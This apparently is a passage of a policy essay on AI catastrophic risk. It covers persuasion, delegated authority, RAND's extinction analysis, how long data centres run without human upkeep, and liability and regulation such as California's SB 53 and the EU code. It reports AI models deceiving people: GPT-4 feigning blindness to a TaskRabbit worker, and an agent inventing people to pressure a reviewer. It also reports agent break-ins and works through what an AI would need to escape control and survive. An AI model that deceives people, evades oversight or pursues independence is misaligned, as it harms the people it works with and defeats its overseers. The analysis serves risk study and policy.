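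The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the attitude experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect in that group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation had disappeared after about four and a half months. An agent that needed somebody's loyalty would therefore have to keep talking to them. The participants in these experiments were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas busy people can ignore a message.

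However, a system looking for a few helpers wouldn't need to persuade the average person. If it contacted a million people and persuaded one in 10,000 to do something harmful, it would have 100 helpers. If one in 1,000 reported the approach, the authorities would also get about 1,000 warnings. Contacting more people makes success more likely but secrecy much harder, so the danger depends partly on whether anyone collects the reports and recognises a pattern.

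Deception can work without changing anybody's opinion. In a test OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. A human tester operated the site for the model, and the errand was trivial, but an honest worker still helped despite good reason for suspicion. In the British incident of July 2026, by contrast, a volunteer refused to approve an agent's code even after the agent invented several people to pressure him.

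### Authority that institutions delegate

A system needs the least skill to cause physical harm when an institution has already given it control. It doesn't have to break into anything or persuade anyone, because equipment or staff act on its output as part of their normal work. Even simple software can kill people this way. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, the pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. The program was dangerous because it had authority over the aircraft and no check worked quickly enough, even though it had no goals and little or no intelligence.

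Institutions can limit the authority they delegate to an AI system by requiring approval for serious actions, comparing independent sources of information and giving staff an override they know how to use. Human approval becomes a weaker check as the number of decisions grows. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 10 of them are dangerous, a reviewer who reads 200 a day at random will see a dangerous one about every five days. Selecting the riskiest decisions for review would help a great deal if the selection doesn't depend on the system under review.

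Delegation also weakens the objection that people could just unplug the system. An institution that has lost its trained staff, like the benefits office described earlier, can't easily go back to the old method, and switching the system off could do more immediate harm than leaving it on. The system still needs people for power and repairs, but people now also need it to dispatch ambulances or balance an electricity grid.

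The most dangerous authority an institution could delegate to an AI system is the power to use weapons. According to The Sociable's summary, a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND found that AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is useful, but it provides no way to verify compliance and doesn't cover AI systems that might advise those humans.

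### From one injury to mass casualties

One of these channels and one failed check are enough to cause local injury. In June 2024, for example, criminals working without an autonomous agent attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. A hospital trust later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. An agent able to carry out a similar attack could cause similar harm, and the results from AISI's ranges suggest that some agents now have much of the necessary skill.

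Killing thousands of people would usually require defeating many safeguards at once. Suppose an attack on any one of ten power plants has a 30% chance of success. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of disabling all ten plants is about 6 in a million. But if the plants run the same software and the attack depends on one flaw in it, the chance could be close to 30%. Having many targets protects people only if the targets don't share weaknesses, and regulators can check for shared weaknesses without knowing anything about AI.

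The number of deaths would still depend on how long the damage lasted. Hospitals have backup generators, and a blackout of a few hours kills far fewer people than one of several weeks. Engineers who can run equipment by hand may therefore save more lives than better security software would.

Pathogens are an exception because an infection can spread from a single release, so an attacker doesn't have to defeat the same defences in every city. A small effect of AI on biological skills would therefore matter more than a similar effect on most other skills. The trial of novices is weak reassurance, since a mass-casualty attack might need only one capable person or group. There is no direct evidence of an AI system causing mass casualties through any of the four channels.

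### RAND's analysis of extinction

The RAND team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, its leader, the scientist Michael Vermeer, explains that the team put its scepticism aside and tested this by working out in detail how AI might kill everyone. They ignored the question of whether AI would want to and asked only whether it could succeed. They considered three kinds of disaster:

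- **Nuclear war.** Launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would be cataclysmic, but the team thinks some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Pandemics.** The team could not rule out extinction, because a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off.
- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live. Industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide might not, but somebody would have to produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of them without effective opposition.

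Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity might not cause extinction. It would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes a collapse from which survivors never recover. RAND's analysis therefore suggests that extinction would be difficult to cause, but it doesn't show that other existential catastrophes would be equally difficult.

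Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to carry out any of these scenarios. It would need to:

1. adopt an objective that led it to cause extinction
2. gain control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. persuade people to help it, and hide its actions for long enough
4. keep operating without people once society began to collapse.

The four channels relate mainly to the second and third requirements. Success in a cyber range or a debate is evidence that AI is acquiring some of the necessary skills, but hacking and persuasion would both have to work against governments that had begun to fight back. Mueller's objection applies to the fourth requirement, because a system that killed the workers who maintain it would soon stop running.

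Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI with lasting control over people would have no need to hurry and could use some people against others. This answers the problem of isolated survivors well, but it assumes that the AI has already won control, which is the most disputed step.

The reply does show a limit to the argument from dependence. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them free. It could pay or threaten them to maintain its machines, as dictators do with their subjects. Permanent loss of control therefore doesn't require the fourth capability, though extinction does. Mueller's objection is much stronger against a scenario where AI suddenly kills everyone than against one where it governs them.

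### How long would a data centre run without people?

The answer depends on what people stop supplying. Electricity would probably go first. A power grid needs operators, repairs and often fuel deliveries, and nobody knows exactly how long a national grid would last without them. When the grid fails, batteries keep a data centre running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Some sites store enough for a few days, but a 100-megawatt site would burn very roughly 650,000 litres a day. If nobody delivered more, most large data centres would stop within days of losing the grid.

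Now suppose that the power stays on, perhaps from a solar farm with batteries, but nobody repairs anything. Meta published useful failure data in its 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The company trained a model on 16,384 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. It attributed 148 of them to faulty processors and 72 to the processors' memory. If each of these 220 events had permanently disabled one processor, the yearly failure rate would be

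220 / (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. At a constant rate, half the processors would still work after more than seven years. They usually sit in servers of eight, however. If one failure disabled the whole server, half the servers would be gone in just under a year.

The true figure probably lies between these two. Some of Meta's processors may have worked again after a restart, and software can sometimes work around a failed one. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work by staff. But the calculation leaves out fans, power supplies and network equipment, and old hardware tends to fail more often.

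Cooling could fail sooner. A hypothetical site might have 12 cooling units and need 10 of them, with each unit breaking down once every two years on average. Without repairs, the third failure would come after about six and a half months, and the site would have to start switching off servers. After about 20 months, it could run only half of them.

| What people stop supplying | What gives out first | Rough survival time |
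|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity and fuel | Backup generators | Hours to days |
| Repairs, while power continues | Cooling, networks and individual servers | Months to a few years, with shrinking capacity |
| New chips, while repairs continue | The stock of spare processors | Several years |

A large data centre contains far more computers than one agent needs. Even on the pessimistic assumption that a single failure disables a server, about 54 of the original 2,048 servers would still work after five years if they had power and cooling. A system might therefore keep a few copies of itself running for years in a well-equipped building. Carrying out the rest of RAND's scenarios would be much harder, because the system would have to act against survivors scattered around the world without new equipment or any way to replace its human maintainers.

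### What better robots would change

Robots that could replace a fan or a failed server would remove the need for technicians inside the building. If 9% of processors failed each year, a site with 16,384 of them would need about 1,500 replacements a year, so a stock of 5,000 spares would last a little over three years. The robots would also have to repair one another, and the site would still need a power supply that ran without people.

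To keep operating indefinitely, robots would have to run the industries that supply spare parts, including mines, chemical works, transport and chip factories. Only a few companies know how to build some of the machines these industries use. The robots would have to maintain and replace the whole system, including themselves. If robots last L years and each builds an average of b new ones a year, the fleet can replace itself only if b × L is at least 1. With a working life of five years, 1,000 robots would have to build 200 new ones every year on top of their other work.

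A fleet of household or warehouse robots would be far from meeting this condition. The robots may be good at their jobs, but they depend on factories staffed by people for every motor and chip. The number of robots in use is therefore a poor measure of how close AI is to independence. A better measure would be how much of the supply chain for robots and chips could keep running if its human workers stayed home for a month.

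Robots would make smaller harms easier long before they could replace an industrial economy. Somebody could take over a networked robot, like other connected equipment, and a mobile robot could do some errands for which an agent now has to hire a person. Using a robot would remove one of the checks described above, which is that a hired person might get suspicious and call the police.

Companies have commercial reasons to automate repairs, transport and factories, even if no AI plans it. Mueller's argument is accurate today, but each of these investments could slightly reduce AI's dependence on people, which the argument relies on. A system that had already gained lasting control could also tell people to build the robots, then wait until it no longer needed human help.

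## What should be done if nobody can tell which description is right?

California, the European Union and the White House all adopted rules or agreements on advanced AI in 2025 and 2026, while researchers still disagreed about whether it threatens human survival. Lawmakers face what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, a law passed early may lock in rules that don't work, but one passed late may leave people exposed to serious harm.

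The two framings lead to different measures, which are easiest to compare by applying them to a particular agent. Suppose an agent publishes a paid newsletter from a rented server, keeps its earnings in a cryptocurrency wallet, and starts sending its subscribers false invoices.

### Making somebody pay

People who favour the governance framing would start by holding whoever launched the agent responsible. Courts don't treat software as a legal actor, so responsibility normally falls on the people who developed, deployed or operated it. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case go ahead against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. An owner who expects to pay for an agent's false invoices has a reason to check what the agent sends and to keep a way to stop it. Qu and colleagues point out that this works less well once an agent has copied itself and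 changed its methods, because a court may be unable to trace the fraud to anything the developer decided.

One option is to give the agent limited legal personality, as the law does for companies. Victims could then sue the agent itself, and a court could fine it or make it carry insurance, without granting it any human rights. But developers could use the agent to avoid liability themselves. If the agent held $5,000 and did $1 million of damage, victims who could sue only the agent would recover half a cent for every dollar they lost. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds, but would also keep some liability for people who made the launch possible or profited from it, especially if they had left out legally required safeguards.

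With that protection in place, it is unclear what legal personality adds. An ordinary company or charity can already own a wallet. Ayrey is setting up a non-profit to do this for Truth Terminal, and victims could sue it. A developer planning a fraud would also be unlikely to register the agent. Compulsory insurance looks more useful, because an insurer would want to see the safeguards before covering the agent.

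### Watching what agents buy

Qu and colleagues would also change the agent's surroundings, for instance by monitoring automated purchases of computing for unusual patterns. A hosting company might notice a customer opening accounts under several names and copying the same files to each. Detecting this is most useful while there are only a few copies to remove.

False alarms limit what a host can do with such a warning. Suppose a host has a million automated customers, 100 of which are agents without an owner, and its detector catches 90% of those agents but wrongly flags 1% of the other customers. It would flag about 10,000 honest customers along with 90 real cases, so fewer than one warning in 100 would be right. Switching off all of them would seriously damage the host's business, but asking them to name a responsible person within a few days would take little effort.

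Hosts could also ask automated customers for a deposit. An agent that cleared $32 a week, like the one in the earlier calculation, would need about six years to save $10,000, which an established business could easily pay. The drawback is that small, honest projects would have to pay too.

Social resilience means making society better at absorbing damage, whatever caused it. For example, banks could delay payments to unfamiliar accounts, which would give the newsletter's subscribers time to notice that an invoice was false. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience. Its advantage is that nobody has to predict which agent will go wrong. But it would do little against a system that had already gained lasting control, so people who expect superintelligence soon are likely to see it as a supplement at best.

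### Limiting what developers build

Someone who puts survival first will usually want to act before anybody launches the agent. A capability threshold requires a developer to test a new model for a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers, and to add safeguards or stop if the model reaches a set level. But companies often set these thresholds themselves and then decide whether a model has reached them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2.

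Limits on autonomy apply to the agent rather than the model. The agent's software might block it from renting a second server, spending more than $100 a day or running past the end of the month without human approval. Such limits would prevent many accidents with little effort, but anyone who wanted an unstoppable agent could remove them from a freely downloadable program.

In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing the frontier, which means slowing work on the most capable models so that safety research and security can catch up. A halt would stop that work altogether. Neither would shut down the newsletter, because its agent could keep using an existing model, but both would delay the better models it might switch to later. Companies paused some work after that summer's incidents. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in July, and OpenAI shut down all work with the family of models behind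 the attack on Hugging Face. But they were responding to particular failures, and a company that slowed all its development would risk losing customers to competitors that didn't.

An international agreement could also bind competitors abroad. It would be much easier to verify for large training runs than for agents. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The 16,384 processors Meta used for Llama 3, each doing roughly 400 trillion calculations a second, would need about six months to reach that threshold, and a site of that size is hard to hide. The newsletter's agent needs only one server, which could be almost anywhere.

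Incident reporting and outside evaluation make sense under either description. A report about the false invoices would help the police find similar frauds and show researchers how agents behave when they control money. An outside evaluator can look for both careless security and signs that a model hides what it can do.

| Measure | Who mainly favours it | Does it work without a known owner? |
|---|---|---|
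| Liability for deployers | Governance side | No, unless somebody else shares the blame |
| Limited legal personality | Governance side | Only if the agent is registered and has assets |
| Seizing funds | Governance side | Only if investigators can reach the money |
| Monitoring purchases of computing | Governance side | Yes, where hosts cooperate |
| Social resilience | Governance side | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | Existential side | Only for models not yet released |
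| Limits on autonomy | Existential side | Only if nobody removes them |
| Paced or halted frontier | Existential side | Yes, but it affects only future models |
| International agreement | Existential side | Yes, in the countries that join |
| Incident reporting | **Both** | Yes, if victims and hosts can report |
| Outside evaluation | **Both** | Only before release |

### When nobody owns the agent

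The hardest case is if the developer released the newsletter's agent anonymously, takes no share of its profits, and left copies running in three countries. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) classify agents by who can govern them. One organisation may control every agent in a system, or several may accept common rules. The newsletter's agent fits neither arrangement. It is a persistent agent on public infrastructure that has no central authority, and no single organisation could apply most of the controls that would work on it.

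Victims would have to find somebody else to sue. The company that made the model, the hosts and the payment services all helped make the fraud possible. But if they were liable for everything their customers' software did, they might refuse to serve automated customers. Qu and colleagues' emphasis on missing safeguards suggests a reasonable limit. A host would share the liability only if it had failed to carry out a required identity check properly. If every company had followed the rules, the victims would get nothing unless an insurance scheme or a public fund covered them.

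Seizing the money would be difficult too. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, but no bank holds the money in a wallet of this kind, and whoever has the wallet's secret key controls it. Investigators could take the funds if they found the key on a server, or they could ask currency exchanges to block the funds. If they missed a second wallet holding just $2,400, a copy that costs $24 a day to run (MiniMax's dollar an hour) could keep going for 100 days without any income.

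If each copy runs a downloaded model, switching the system off requires all three hosts to act, because a single surviving copy could start new ones. A court in one country usually can't order a host in another to act. If each host independently has an 80% chance of acting within a week, the chance that all three do is about 51%.

Qu and colleagues concede that strict laws would discourage law-abiding developers more than anonymous ones. So for agents like this one, governments would probably achieve more by imposing duties on hosts and exchanges, which can be located and have something to lose, than by increasing the penalties for a developer nobody can find.

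### How existing rules mix the two framings

California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), combines a concern about losing control of AI with fairly ordinary corporate regulation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons such as pathogens, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

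Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, their capability thresholds and their use of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

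Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The attack on Hugging Face probably would not qualify. The definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk, but OpenAI's agents rarely tried to hide anything from people. Because the law counts only single incidents, it also leaves out most accumulative risk, such as thousands of small frauds.

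Critics and supporters of the law agree that it is limited. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of good AI governance and found that it met them only partially or vaguely. Ziosi defends disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later laws, provided public bodies can check what companies claim. One of the report's thirteen authors has since moved to Anthropic, but this recommendation would do little to ease the demands on AI companies.

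The European Union's closest equivalent is the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs describe the code as a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Those obligations are binding, and under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

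Both framings appear in the code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch policy organisation, describes a wider list that includes harm to fundamental rights and democratic processes, so the code covers some of the gradual damage that California leaves out. The law firm BCLP says providers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits that description much better than California's.

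The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which six companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. These are familiar tools of corporate governance, but one promise directly addresses loss of control. The companies will ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, which will make it hard to compare the companies' results.

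In early December the companies were still setting up these controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that they agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

California's law still stood, but Congress could override it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year came from the executive branch, and none was a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. California's law requires transparency and incident reporting but not audits. In November one of the bill's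 sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

American proposals for the next round of laws mix the framings even more openly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's revised bill would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. They also describe a plan from a group of business leaders that combines incident reporting and liability with a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California's recommendations of 18 November include safety standards, continuing oversight and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

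The law, the code and the accord apply to companies that make the most advanced models. Somebody who launched the newsletter's agent on a smaller, downloadable model would have no duties under any of them. Ordinary fraud laws would still apply, but the police could enforce them only if they found that person.

### When a strict policy pays for itself

Take a strict policy that costs 1 unit. An AI catastrophe would cost 200 units, and the policy would remove a tenth of that loss. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the policy, the policy pays for itself when

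0.1 × 200 × p > 1, or p > 5%.

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5% is right at this threshold. His later estimate of more than 10% would justify the policy, while anyone who put the risk at 1% should reject it. The result depends just as much on the other numbers. For example, the threshold would fall to 2.5% if the policy removed a fifth of the loss, and rise to 10% if it removed only a twentieth.

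Narayanan and Kapoor object that centralised control creates dangers of its own. If governments let only a few companies build powerful models, many services will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could make them all fail. Those companies, or the officials who supervise them, would also have unusual power that they could abuse.

The calculation can include this. Suppose the policy adds a probability q of a different catastrophe that is equally costly. It then pays for itself only when

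20p > 1 + 200q, or p > 5% + 10q.

Each percentage point of new danger raises the threshold for p by ten points, because the policy removes only a tenth of the old danger but adds all of the new one. If q is 1%, p has to exceed 15%. If q is 9.5% or more, the policy can't do more good than harm, even if the original catastrophe is certain.

This is a powerful objection to policies that concentrate control, but q varies greatly between policies. A licence that only three companies can obtain might carry a substantial risk, while a duty to report incidents carries almost none. A halt that applied to everyone would give no company exclusive use of better models, although somebody would need the power to enforce it. Only the concentration that a policy adds should count against it, and supporters of licensing can point out that the industry is already concentrated, since only six companies and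 the president signed the White House accord.

### The precautionary reply

Supporters of strict measures may answer that 200 is far too small a number for the end of humanity. People can recover from an expensive policy but not from extinction, so on this view they should take precautions without waiting for a reliable probability. If the loss is 200,000 units instead, and the policy adds no danger, the policy is worth adopting whenever p exceeds 0.005%. Few people who take the subject seriously are confident that the risk is lower than that.

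The weakness of this reply is that a strict policy might also lead to something irreversible. Permanent rule by a small group that controlled all powerful AI would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. If both losses are 200,000 units, the condition becomes

p > 0.005% + 10q.

Raising the stakes has made the cost of the policy negligible, but it hasn't changed the comparison between p and 10q. Adopting the policy and rejecting it both carry some risk of permanent disaster, so a government that refused to run any such risk could do neither. Precaution is therefore a good argument against letting ordinary costs decide the matter, but it can't show that a particular restriction is safer than none.

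When both probabilities are uncertain, measures with a very small q have a clear advantage. Some are worth having even if p is zero, such as a reporting scheme that costs 0.1 units a year and prevents 0.2 units of ordinary fraud.

Reporting could also show whether stricter measures are necessary. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case p is 20%, and an 80% chance that there is no danger. Overall, p is then 4%, and the strict policy narrowly fails the original test. If reports revealed whether the danger was real, a government could adopt the policy only when it was needed. It would gain 20 × 0.2 − 1 = 3 units in one case out of five, so the information would be worth 0.6 units on average.

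This works only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe and while the policy can still work. Governments could improve the odds by preparing strict measures in advance. For example, a legislature might authorise regulators to halt a particular model for 90 days if outside evaluators found that it had a specified ability, with any extension requiring a new vote. The expiry date would keep q down, and regulators wouldn't have to wait for a new law during an emergency.

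They would still need good information, and California's first public summary of critical safety incidents may not provide much. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a summary every year from 1 January 2027, with the details anonymised and combined. Because the law defines these incidents so narrowly, the first summary could be almost empty, even after a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations.
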